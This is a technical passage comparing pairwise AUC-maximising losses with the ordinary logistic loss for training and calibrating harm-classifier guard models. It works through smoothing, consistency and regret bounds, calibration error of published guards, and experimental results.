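The bracket equals 1 when harmful message *i* outscores harmless message *j*, and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the objective responds to a very small change in it. Because the objective counts pairs, such a change nearly always leaves it the same. In the earlier example of seven messages, raising the harmful message's score from 0.6 to 0.65 leaves AUC at 10/12. Raising it to 0.71, just past the harmless message at 0.7, makes AUC jump to 11/12. The gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve AUC.

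Biostatisticians deal with this by replacing the jump with a smooth step. They use $\Phi(d/h)$ in place of the bracket, where $d$ is the harmful score minus the harmless score, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $h$ is a bandwidth that controls how gradual the step is. A pair with $d = 0$ then counts as half correct, and a pair with a large positive $d$ counts as almost fully correct.

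The bandwidth is awkward to choose. With *h* = 0.1, the smoothed AUC of the seven messages is 0.829, close to the true 0.833. With *h* = 1 it is only 0.616, because even pairs in the right order count for little more than half. With *h* = 0.01 it matches the true value almost exactly, but the closest pair is now ten bandwidths apart and the gradient has practically vanished again. Meisner and colleagues set the bandwidth separately for each hospital by the rule

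$$h = \sigma\, n^{-1/3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores at the start of training and *n* is the number of patients. With 1,000 patients, *h* is a tenth of the spread. For the seven messages the rule would give about 0.15.

The smoothed AUC can also have several peaks, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at one that isn't the highest. Meisner and colleagues suggest starting from the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression. They also fix the length of the coefficient vector at 1, because doubling every coefficient doubles every score without changing their order.

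Chen and Huang start with heavy smoothing, when there are likely to be fewer peaks, then shrink the bandwidth by a fifth in each round. In a simulation with 100 people and three markers, their method found a combination with an AUC of 0.8764 on the training data, compared with 0.8756 for normal smoothing at a fixed bandwidth. With 2,000 people, both methods reached an AUC of 0.8652. The details of smoothing seem to matter little once the sample is reasonably large.

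### Pairwise losses and their gradient weights

Machine learning researchers more often choose a convex function $\varphi(d)$ that is large when the harmless message scores higher, then minimise its average over all pairs. For a linear model, every local minimum of this loss is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can find the best solution from any starting point. The gradient weight, $-\varphi'(d)$, measures how hard a training step pushes the two scores in a pair apart.

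The next table gives this weight for a badly misordered pair, in which the harmful message scores 3 points below the harmless one, and for a comfortably ordered pair, in which it scores 2 points above. The scores are raw outputs, such as logits, not probabilities. The hinge, squared hinge and square losses use a margin of 1, so each loss reaches zero when the harmful message leads by one point.

| Loss | $\varphi(d)$ | Weight at $d = -3$ | Weight at $d = 2$ |
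|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-d)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0, 1-d)^2$ | 8 | 0 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | $e^{-d}$ | 20.1 | 0.14 |
| Square | $(1-d)^2$ | 8 | −2 |
| Normal smoothing, $h = 1$ | $1-\Phi(d)$ | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The losses differ most in how they weight badly misordered pairs. Under the exponential loss, a misordered pair with a gap of 3 gets a weight of 20, so one mislabelled message can dominate a training step. The logistic weight never exceeds 1. Normal smoothing gives the badly misordered pair less than a tenth of the weight of the pair that is already in order, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the classifier is wrong. Neither the exponential loss nor normal smoothing looks attractive for harm classifiers, because human raters often disagree about harm and developers especially want to correct very low scores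 on dangerous messages.

The square loss gives the well-ordered pair a negative weight, so training pulls the two scores back together even though their order is correct. *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2020) shows that easy examples can make a model worse for this reason, and that the loss is also sensitive to wrong labels.

### Which losses lead to the best AUC

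A pairwise loss is a stand-in for the count of misordered pairs, so minimising it may not maximise AUC. A loss is consistent with AUC if driving its average to the lowest possible value always drives AUC to its highest possible value, whatever the distribution of messages. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that a loss is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing in $d$, with a negative slope at $d = 0$. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses all meet these conditions.

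The plain hinge loss is not differentiable at $d = 1$, where it has a corner, and Gao and Zhou prove that it is inconsistent with AUC. Their counterexample needs only three messages. Suppose they are equally common and raters would call them harmful 40%, 45% and 60% of the time. The best ranking puts them in that order, but the scores that minimise the hinge loss are 0, 0 and 1, which tie the first two. To separate them, the model would have to move the second message closer to the third or the third further from the first, and either change adds more hinge loss than the separation saves. The tie lowers AUC from 0.589 to 0.578.

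That is a small drawback. It would disappear if the text of a message fully determined whether it is harmful, since Gao and Zhou show that the hinge loss is consistent in that case, but harm labels are rarely that clear-cut.

The square loss also fails Gao and Zhou's condition, because it increases once $d$ passes 1. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2013) proved separately, in *One-Pass AUC Optimization*, that it is still consistent.

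Training never reaches the exact minimum, so it helps to know how much AUC an imperfect solution can lose. For the pairwise logistic loss, Gao and Zhou prove that

$$\text{AUC}^* - \text{AUC} \le 2\sqrt{L - L^*}$$

where $\text{AUC}^*$ is the best possible AUC, $L$ is the average pairwise loss and $L^*$ is its lowest possible value. To guarantee an AUC within 0.01 of the best, a developer would have to bring the loss within 0.000025 of its minimum. When harm is perfectly predictable from the text, a tighter bound applies and 0.007 is enough. These are worst cases, and real shortfalls may be much smaller.

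Consistency, however, assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any score to any message, whereas the original argument for AUC training began with models that can't. In the swear-word example, all five convex losses in the table give a negative *w*, as logistic regression does. The four pairs that involve the song lyrics have a difference of −8 swear words and the other twelve have a difference of +1, so the average difference is negative, and a convex loss with a negative slope at zero can't have its minimum at a positive *w*. The losses that are easiest to minimise can therefore reproduce the failure that AUC training was supposed to prevent. Normal smoothing does better, giving a smoothed AUC of 0.56 for a positive *w* and 0.44 for a negative one with the bandwidth from the rule that Meisner and colleagues use (about 1.5 here).

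If a model is flexible enough to escape this problem, there is little theoretical reason to prefer training on pairs. The scores that minimise the pairwise logistic loss are the log-odds of harm plus an arbitrary constant, so they rank examples in the same order as the scores that minimise the ordinary logistic loss. Any advantage of pairwise training in a large guard model has to come from how training behaves with limited data and time.

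### One training step

Early methods scaled poorly because a large dataset contains a huge number of pairs. The first, which Yang and Ying date to 1999, used quadratic programming with a number of constraints that grew with the square of the number of examples. Another compared each negative with a single positive, which is a rough approximation when the positives differ greatly. Later methods kept a small random sample of past examples and compared each new example with those.

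With a neural network, the usual approach is to form pairs only within each mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one update. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", a training step with the pairwise logistic loss could look like this:

```
P = 16 random messages labelled harmful
N = 16 random messages labelled harmless

for each message x in P and N:
    s(x) = logit of "unsafe" - logit of "safe"

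loss = 0
for each p in P:
    for each n in N:
        d = s(p) - s(n)
        loss = loss + log(1 + exp(-d))
loss = loss / (16 * 16)

compute the gradient of loss with respect to the model's parameters
move the parameters a small step against the gradient
```

The model processes 32 messages, just as it would with the ordinary logistic loss. The 256 subtractions take almost no time by comparison. A developer who prefers the squared hinge loss only has to replace the logarithm with $\max(0, 1-d)^2$.

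Every batch must contain both classes, or there are no pairs to train on. If 1% of messages are harmful and a developer draws 32 at random, about 72% of batches will contain no harmful messages. Drawing a fixed number from each class ensures that every batch has pairs, and it doesn't distort the objective because every possible pair is still equally likely to appear. Under the ordinary logistic loss, the same rebalancing would shift the predicted odds of harm.

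The other solution is a bigger batch. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Airbnb uses to predict which bookings will need customer support. They trained it on the pairwise logistic loss, with batches of 5,000 because such bookings are rare. But their network has only three small hidden layers, and a guard with billions of parameters would need far more memory to train on batches of 5,000 long prompts.

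To train for adjusted AUC instead, a developer can skip every pair whose messages are in different languages, average the loss over each harmful message's remaining pairs, and then average over the harmful messages. Meisner and colleagues do the equivalent with hospitals in place of languages. Batch size becomes a tighter constraint, because with 17 languages, a batch of 32 messages can't hold even one pair from each.

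Two things that the ordinary loss provides are missing from this step. A guard trained on next-token prediction also learns to put nearly all its probability on the permitted words, and the pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two logits, so a developer who wants written verdicts would have to keep some of the original loss. The scores also lose their anchor. Adding 5 to every score changes no difference and therefore no loss, which means that a score of zero no longer corresponds to even odds. Kim and colleagues repair this afterwards with Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters to turn a raw score *s* into a probability:

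$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ws+b)}}$$

With a positive *w*, this step leaves the ranking alone.

### Replacing pairs with averages

The square loss makes it possible to do without pairs altogether. Let *a* be the average harmful score and *b* the average harmless score. Then

$$\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j}\big(1 - s_i^+ + s_j^-\big)^2 = \text{Var}(s^+) + \text{Var}(s^-) + (1-a+b)^2$$

For the seven messages, the average over all 12 pairs is 0.5725. The right-hand side, computed from two variances and two averages, is 0.0422 + 0.0519 + 0.4784 = 0.5725. Minimising the loss makes the scores within each class more alike and moves the class averages one point apart.

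For a linear model, this means a program can read each message once and then discard it. The algorithm that Gao and colleagues propose keeps only the average of the input features for each class and a matrix, also for each class, of how those features vary together. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of features but not with the number of messages. With 1,000 features, each matrix has a million entries.

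In a neural network the features themselves change during training, so stored averages go out of date. A mini-batch gives only a rough estimate of *a* and *b*, and squaring a rough estimate introduces a systematic error. Ying, Wen and Lyu (2016), in *Stochastic Online AUC Maximization*, got round this by rewriting the objective as a min-max problem, in which training minimises over some quantities while maximising over another. The rewriting uses the fact that $u^2$ is the largest value of $2\alpha u - \alpha^2$ over all choices of $\alpha$. With this substitution, the square loss becomes

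$$\min_{\theta,a,b}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \ \mathbb{E}_+\big[(s-a)^2 - 2\alpha s\big] + \mathbb{E}_-\big[(s-b)^2 + 2\alpha s\big] + 2\alpha - \alpha^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}_+$ and $\mathbb{E}_-$ are averages over harmful and harmless messages. Every term now involves at most one message. At each step, the algorithm moves $\theta$, *a* and *b* to lower the objective and moves $\alpha$ to raise it. With suitable weights for the two classes, it can work through messages one at a time, and a batch with no harmful messages is no longer useless.

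The drawback is that the developer must use the square loss, which pulls well-ordered pairs together. Yuan and colleagues reduce this problem by forbidding negative values of $\alpha$, which takes one changed line of code. Training then stops pulling the two class averages together once they are far enough apart. The variance terms remain, however, so a harmful message that scores far above the harmful average still gets pulled back towards it.

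The shortcut doesn't extend to the hinge, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses, because their gradient weights generally can't be recovered from class averages and variances, according to *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*. The paper also compares direct training on pairs with Deep-AUC, a method based on the min-max form. Direct training had the higher AUC in 13 of 17 combinations of task and model. The median difference was only 0.3 percentage points, although in one case AUC rose from 55.6% to 62.7%. Some of that lead may reflect a wider choice of settings, because the direct method used whichever configuration did best on validation data. Either way, the number of pairs is no longer a good reason to avoid AUC training.

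## The case for keeping the logistic loss

The logistic loss trains a model to estimate the probability that each message is harmful. Defenders of the loss argue that no score ranks messages better than this probability, and that a close estimate ranks them almost as well. They also want the probabilities themselves, because a platform can weigh an 80% chance of harm against the damage a wrongful block would do, which it can't do with a score whose zero point is arbitrary.

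### Why the true probability ranks best

Suppose that messages come in four kinds, and that a platform will accept false alarms on 10% of harmless messages.

| Kind | Share of harmful messages | Share of harmless messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| B | 30% | 8% | 3.75 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| D | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |

The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second, so it gives the true-positive rate gained per unit of false-positive rate. Flagging A and B reaches the 10% false-positive limit and catches 70% of harmful messages. No other choice within that limit catches more, because the platform would have to swap messages with a ratio of at least 3.75 for messages with a ratio of at most 0.67.

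The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $f_+$ and $f_-$ be the frequencies of a message among harmful and harmless messages. Let *R* be the set of messages whose ratio exceeds some number *c*, and let *S* be any other set whose false-positive rate is no higher than that of *R*. Messages that are only in *R* have $f_+ > c f_-$, and messages that are only in *S* have $f_+ \le c f_-$, so

$$\text{TPR}(R)-\text{TPR}(S)=\sum_{R\setminus S}f_+-\sum_{S\setminus R}f_+\ \ge\ c\Big(\sum_{R\setminus S}f_--\sum_{S\setminus R}f_-\Big)=c\,\big(\text{FPR}(R)-\text{FPR}(S)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

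By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), sorting messages by likelihood ratio gives an ROC curve at least as high as any other at every false-positive rate. Sorting by probability of harm gives the same order, because by Bayes' rule the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the overall odds, which are the same for every message. Gao and Zhou add that a score reaches the maximum AUC only if it puts any two messages with different probabilities of harm in the right order.

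The logistic loss trains a model to score each message with the probability that it is harmful. If that probability is $\eta$ and the model gives a score of $q$, the expected loss is $-\eta\log q-(1-\eta)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=\eta$. For a message that raters would call harmful 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.611 at a score of 0.3 and 0.693 at a score of 0.5.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) apply the likelihood-ratio argument directly to a guard model, LLaDA-Guard. The model hides some of a message's words and predicts them twice, once given that the message is safe and once given that it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. They train this score on the logistic loss, with an extra term that rewards accurate prediction of the hidden words.

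However, the lemma applies to true likelihoods, and LLaDA-Guard only estimates them. Its area under the precision-recall curve averaged 92.7 over six benchmarks, compared with 94.1 for the largest Qwen3Guard, which predicts a verdict in the usual way. The two guards also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, but it does show that scoring by likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee the best ranking.

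A more basic reply from supporters of AUC training is that the argument assumes the model can represent the true probability, which the classifier that counts swear words can't do. A large language model is much less limited, but it still learns from a finite number of labels.

### When the estimate is only nearly right

A model's ranking regret is the best possible AUC minus its own AUC. Its logistic regret is its expected logistic loss minus the lowest expected logistic loss any score could reach. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2018) proves that a small logistic regret guarantees a small ranking regret.

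The proof has two main steps. If a model puts two messages in the wrong order, the errors in their scores must add up to at least the gap between their true probabilities. Averaging over pairs shows that the ranking regret is at most the average error $|q-\eta|$ divided by $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of messages that are harmful. Next, an error of $q-\eta$ raises the expected logistic loss by at least $2(q-\eta)^2$. In the example above, scoring 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises it by 0.082, just over the minimum of 0.08. Agarwal calls losses with a quadratic minimum of this kind strongly proper. Together, the steps give

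$$\text{AUC}^*-\text{AUC}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)}\sqrt{L-L^*}$$

where *L* is now the model's ordinary logistic loss and $L^*$ is its lowest possible value. The bound loosens quickly as harm becomes rarer. The last column shows what it guarantees for a model whose loss is 0.0001 above the minimum.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Factor in front of the square root | Largest possible AUC shortfall |
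|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.028 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.079 |
| 1% | 71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 708 | no guarantee |

This is partly a matter of scale, because the loss is smaller when harm is rare. A classifier that scores every message at the overall rate of harm has a logistic loss of 0.693 when half of messages are harmful and 0.056 when 1% are. But the smaller loss doesn't make up for the larger factor. If the text fully determines whether a message is harmful, this constant score has a ranking regret of 0.5 in both cases, while the bound is 2.4 when half of messages are harmful and 17 when 1% are.

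The dependence on *p* arises because AUC measures misordered pairs as a share of only the pairs with one harmful and one harmless message. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, measure them as a share of all pairs, so their bound, $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{L-L^*}$, does not depend on the rate of harm. When 1% of messages are harmful, only about 2% of random pairs contain one of each. Dividing their bound by this share, $2p(1-p)$, gives Agarwal's exactly.

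A developer can remove the dependence by giving harmful and harmless messages equal total weight in the loss. Agarwal reports that Kotłowski and colleagues had earlier bounded ranking regret by $2\sqrt{L-L^*}$ for this balanced loss, which is the same form as the bound for the pairwise logistic loss. She objects that the right weights depend on the true rate of harm, which the developer has to estimate, but this is a small problem with a million labelled messages from the right population. Balancing also shifts the predicted odds of harm, but if 1% of messages are harmful, the developer can correct this by dividing the odds by 99.

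Agarwal also gives a tighter bound for cases in which few messages have nearly the same probability of harm. At best, cutting the excess loss by a factor of 100 reduces this bound by a factor of about 22, instead of 10. This tighter bound probably doesn't apply to harm data, because most messages are plainly harmless and have probabilities close to zero.

These bounds don't help when the model can't get near the minimum loss. The best logistic fit for the swear-word classifier has a loss of about 0.67, while the lowest possible loss is zero, so Agarwal's bound allows a shortfall of 2.3, even though no shortfall can exceed 1. The bounds also don't show which loss needs fewer examples to produce a good ranking, a question Agarwal leaves open.

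### AdaBoost and RankBoost

With the exponential loss, training on pairs and training on single examples lead to the same ranking. AdaBoost, like RankBoost, adds up many crude rules, but it minimises the exponential loss on single examples rather than pairs. Gao and Zhou prove that in the limit of infinite data, both algorithms maximise AUC and accuracy, although RankBoost's scores need a suitable threshold after training to maximise accuracy.

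A little algebra shows why. Let *A* be the average of $e^{-s}$ over harmful messages and *B* the average of $e^{s}$ over harmless ones. Because $e^{-(s_+-s_-)}=e^{-s_+}e^{s_-}$, the pairwise exponential loss is simply *AB*. The single-example loss is $pA+(1-p)B$. Adding a constant *c* to every score leaves *AB* unchanged but changes the single-example loss, which at the best choice of *c* becomes

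$$\min_c\ \big[\,pAe^{-c}+(1-p)Be^{c}\,\big]=2\sqrt{p(1-p)\,AB}$$

Whatever lowers one loss therefore lowers the other. This algebra holds even with finite data or an incorrect model, as long as the model can add a constant to all its scores. Gao and Zhou mention an earlier finite-sample equivalence by Rudin and Schapire, which assumed that the two classes contribute equally to the loss, as they do at the best *c*.

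Under the exponential loss, which guard developers rarely use, training on pairs can't make up for a model that is too simple. The pairwise logistic loss doesn't split into a product, so it can still produce a different ranking from the single-example version when the model is restricted or data are limited.

### What the probabilities are for

Calibration is most useful when a platform has to weigh different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that missing a harmful message costs *m* and flagging a harmless one costs *f*. Flagging a message with probability *q* of harm is worthwhile if $qm>(1-q)f$, which means

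$$q>\frac{f}{f+m}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. If that ratio changes, a platform with calibrated scores can calculate the new threshold without labelling more messages. If the scores aren't calibrated, the same calculation gives the wrong threshold.

Probabilities also help with review and appeals. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards as routers that block some messages, pass others and defer the rest. Overconfident mistakes let harm through without review, and correct but underconfident scores fill the review queue. If a platform blocks 1,000 messages with an average probability of harm of 0.9, it can expect about 100 of the blocks to be wrong and plan its appeals staffing accordingly.

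Deferral can work without good calibration. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard for text and images that passed the half of cases it was least confident about to someone else. Its error rate was 5.5% on the cases it kept, compared with 17.2% on all cases. Na credits the guard's calibration, but picking the least confident half only requires ranking the cases correctly by confidence. Making every score more extreme by the same factor would have changed the guard's calibration but left the same cases in each half.

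A pairwise loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, so the costs formula and the staffing estimate don't work with the raw scores. The problem is worse for a developer who trains on adjusted AUC, using only pairs in the same language. The level is then undetermined for each language separately, so all Spanish scores could rise by 3 points relative to English ones without changing the loss.

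Training with the logistic loss sets the level of the scores by making their average equal to the share of harmful messages in the training data. This is because the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's constant term is the average score minus that share, and the derivative is zero at the minimum. If the model has a separate constant for each language, the two are equal within each language too.

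### How well calibrated guard models are

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by the probability that the model gives to its own verdict, then averages the gap between this confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 72 are correct, and 20 verdicts with 65% confidence, of which 11 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

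In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found all of them poorly calibrated on average. They consider an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% poor, and the lowest averages were 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%.

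Lek and colleagues measured ranking and calibration for the same guards. The table shows seven of the 13 they tested. The first column averages over six benchmarks, and the others add a seventh that contains only harmless prompts.

| Guard | Area under precision-recall curve | ECE (%) | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8 | 0.33 |
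| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6 | 11.8 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8 | 16.1 | 0.51 |

Qwen3Guard ranks messages best but has the second-highest calibration error in the table. Llama Guard 4's logistic loss is more than twice the 0.693 it would get by scoring every message 0.5, presumably because a few very confident mistakes dominate the average. Training on a loss close to the logistic loss evidently doesn't ensure good probabilities on new data.

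Some of the error reflects disagreement about what counts as harm, since a guard can be well calibrated for one policy and badly calibrated for another. Qwen3Guard's ECE is 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation test set and 3.2% on a set of chatbot replies. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which has a much lower F1 than loose mode on the OpenAI set.

Unfamiliar formats cause larger calibration errors. Every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one format absent from its training data, such as logs of AI agents using tools. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen3Guard on several versions of each case, adding a penalty that was heavier for overconfidence than for underconfidence. Average ECE on three unfamiliar benchmarks fell by 35.4 points. F1 rose by 45.1 points, so much of the improvement in ECE probably came from correcting confident mistakes rather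 than from lowering confidence.

Na's guard is the best evidence that training on yes-or-no labels can produce good probabilities. It reads a message in a single pass and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. For a guard that wrote out its reasoning first, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, so adjusting the threshold would change almost none of its decisions.

### Recalibrating after training

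Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides every logit gap by one number, *T*. With *T* = 2, a gap of 4 becomes 2 and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The scaling leaves AUC unchanged, and in Na's test it reduced ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Temperature scaling works less well without labels from the population the guard is used on. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. Average ECE changed by at most 3.3 points, and for one guard, MD-Judge, it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried a method that needs no labels, which measures the guard's bias towards one verdict on an empty message and corrects for it. This lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

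Supporters of AUC training can fairly say that the logistic loss has much less of an advantage if a guard needs new labels for calibration anyway. Temperature scaling alone won't calibrate a pairwise model, because it leaves a gap of zero at zero and the model's overall level may be wrong. Platt scaling also fits a constant, so it can correct the level.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) supports this reply with evidence from outside content moderation. It studies a gate that decides which inputs to send to a simpler model, using a threshold set on held-out data to limit the rate of violations. The limit holds even if the gate's scores are badly calibrated, because the threshold is adjusted to compensate. Recalibration cut ECE from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs sent to the simpler model by at most 2.5 percentage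 points. That share depended mainly on AUC, although better calibration made the threshold more stable in small samples.

Calibrating scores after AUC training still requires held-out labels in every stratum. If a language's scores have the right spread and need only a constant added to correct their level, the 95% margin of error on that constant is at least about $3.9/\sqrt{n}$ on the log-odds scale, where *n* is the number of labelled messages. With the 435 Swahili items in UbuntuGuard, a score of 0.5 could stand for a true probability between about 0.45 and 0.55. With the 39 Nyanja items, the range is about 0.35 to 0.65, and wider still if most items are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Logistic training on all languages together at least gives Nyanja scores a rough starting level, while training only on pairs within each language does not constrain that level.

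## What experiments comparing the two losses show

In most direct comparisons, a model trained for AUC and the same model trained on the logistic loss reach nearly the same AUC. Training for AUC has produced a clearly higher AUC when the data contained outliers that a linear model couldn't fit, and has fairly often produced a higher one when positives were rare. It has also produced an AUC more than ten points lower when the pairwise loss was a poor choice or training started from a bad point. These results come from medical data, photographs and general text tasks, not from harm classifiers.

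### Linear models

Meisner and colleagues used simulated patients to test direct training without the variance penalty. They fitted a weighted sum of two markers to 200 patients from each of six hospitals, then measured adjusted AUC at 44 other hospitals. They compared direct training with ordinary logistic regression and a robust form of it that limits the influence of any one patient. The table gives averages over 1,000 repeats, including results from larger simulations with 50 and 500 training hospitals.

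| Simulation | Direct training | Logistic regression | Robust logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, 6 hospitals | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| 5% outliers, 6 hospitals | 0.686 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
| 5% outliers, 50 hospitals | 0.684 | 0.623 | 0.647 |
| 5% outliers, 500 hospitals | 0.680 | 0.622 | 0.633 |
| Eight of ten markers missing, 6 hospitals | 0.645 | 0.633 | 0.628 |

The outliers do more than add extreme values. In the first four simulations, the log-odds of disease are

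$$\theta_0 + 4x_1 - 3x_2 - (x_1 - x_2)^3$$

where $\theta_0$ varies by hospital. For an ordinary patient, the gap between the markers is typically about 0.2. If the markers' sum stays fixed, a gap of that size adds 0.7 to the log-odds through the linear terms and subtracts only 0.008 through the cubic one, so a weighted sum fits well. For an outlier, the gap is typically about 2, which adds 7 and subtracts 8. The usual pattern reverses, as it did for the message quoting song lyrics in the swear-word example, and a few such cases pull the logistic fit away from the pattern that holds for everyone else.

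More data didn't help logistic regression, whose AUC stayed at 0.62 as the training set grew from 1,200 patients in the six-hospital simulation to 10,000 in the largest one. The shortfall comes from the model's functional form, which a larger sample can't change.

The gain was much smaller when disease depended on ten markers but only two were available. Training directly for AUC gave an AUC 0.012 higher than logistic regression on average, while each method's AUC typically varied by 0.016 to 0.020 between simulated studies.

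On real patients, the advantage of direct training nearly disappeared. Meisner and colleagues combined three blood and urine markers to detect kidney injury in 962 heart-surgery patients at six hospitals. On the patients used to fit the weights, direct training had an adjusted AUC of 0.6918, compared with 0.6878 for both logistic regression and its robust version. After correction for overfitting, the figures were 0.6825 for direct training, 0.6819 for logistic regression and 0.6820 for the robust version. The correction lowered the AUC by 0.0093 for direct training and 0.0059 for logistic regression. Some extra overfitting is to be expected from a method that tunes its weights to the evaluation measure.

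### Language models

The most relevant comparison for guard models is *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, by Jia Chen and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on eight yes-or-no tasks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. Two tasks ask whether an online comment expresses annoyance or fear. The other six, from the ANLI, SNLI and WANLI datasets, give the model two sentences and ask whether one implies or contradicts the other, rather than doing neither.

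The table shows AUC on test data as a percentage, averaged over five runs. In the last column, training starts with a short warm-up on the ordinary logistic loss and then switches to the pairwise squared hinge loss.

| Task | Positives in training data | Ordinary logistic | Pairwise logistic | Squared hinge | Squared hinge after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 5.7% | 83.0 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
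| Fear | 1.4% | 95.2 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| ANLI round 1, implies | 43% | 86.0 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| ANLI round 3, contradicts | 50% | 72.4 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| ANLI round 3, implies | 50% | 80.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| SNLI, implies | 50% | 96.7 | 91.2 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| WANLI, contradicts | 50% | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| WANLI, implies | 50% | 86.5 | 71.1 | 86.4 | 86.3 |

The pairwise logistic loss did worse than the ordinary logistic loss on all eight tasks, by 5.8 points on average. It also did worse on all eight with DistilBERT, an older and much smaller encoder. In theory, the scores that minimise the two losses rank messages in the same order, so the gap must come from how training proceeds with limited data and time. Some of the gap may be due to the learning rate, which Chen and colleagues kept the same for every loss.

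Squared hinge loss roughly matched the ordinary logistic loss on most tasks. On the annoyance task, it raised AUC by about two points, cutting the share of misordered pairs from 17.0% to 15.1%. This gain was the largest of eight differences, and its 95% confidence interval, based on five runs of each method, is about 0.4 to 3.5 points.

There are other reasons for caution about the annoyance result. DistilBERT scored 84.0 on this task with the ordinary logistic loss, one point more than the much larger Qwen model, so Qwen's baseline may be unusually weak. Squared hinge didn't improve DistilBERT when used from the start of training (83.9), and it added only 0.3 points after a warm-up. Chen and colleagues also tried several margins for the pairwise losses, a setting the ordinary logistic loss doesn't have.

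The result for fear is more convincing. Squared hinge after a warm-up gained 1.8 points with Qwen and 1.7 with DistilBERT.

### Rare positives

Squared hinge gained most on annoyance and fear, the only two text tasks with few positives. Among the eight main image tasks in the same paper, the largest gain was in telling rare dog breeds from related ones. Only 3% of the training images for that task were positives, and AUC rose from 91.3 to 95.8.

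Earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit this pattern. They removed positives from four standard image datasets until only 1% of the training images were positive, then trained two kinds of network on each. Their modified square loss beat the ordinary logistic loss in all eight cases, by 1.8 to 9.1 points, with an average of 4.3.

Simply giving positives more weight in the logistic loss might have achieved part of this. Yuan and colleagues also tried focal loss, a variant of the logistic loss that can do so, and found little improvement. But they weighted positives at most three times as heavily as negatives, and when 1% of examples are positive, balancing the classes requires a ratio of 99 to 1.

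Their best-known result is weaker evidence for AUC training. In August 2020 they took first place in CheXpert, a Stanford competition to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, with a mean AUC of 0.9305. Stanford's baseline scored 0.9065, but the runner-up, trained on the logistic loss, scored 0.9299. With 500 patients, a difference of 0.0006 is too small to separate the two entries. The winning entry also averaged five networks for each condition, all of them first trained on the logistic loss.

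Yuan and colleagues compared losses on a single network using a melanoma dataset. AUC rose from 0.9285 with the logistic loss to 0.9357 with their AUC loss. But they trained for 35 passes through the data with the AUC loss and only 16 with the logistic loss, so longer training may explain some of the difference.

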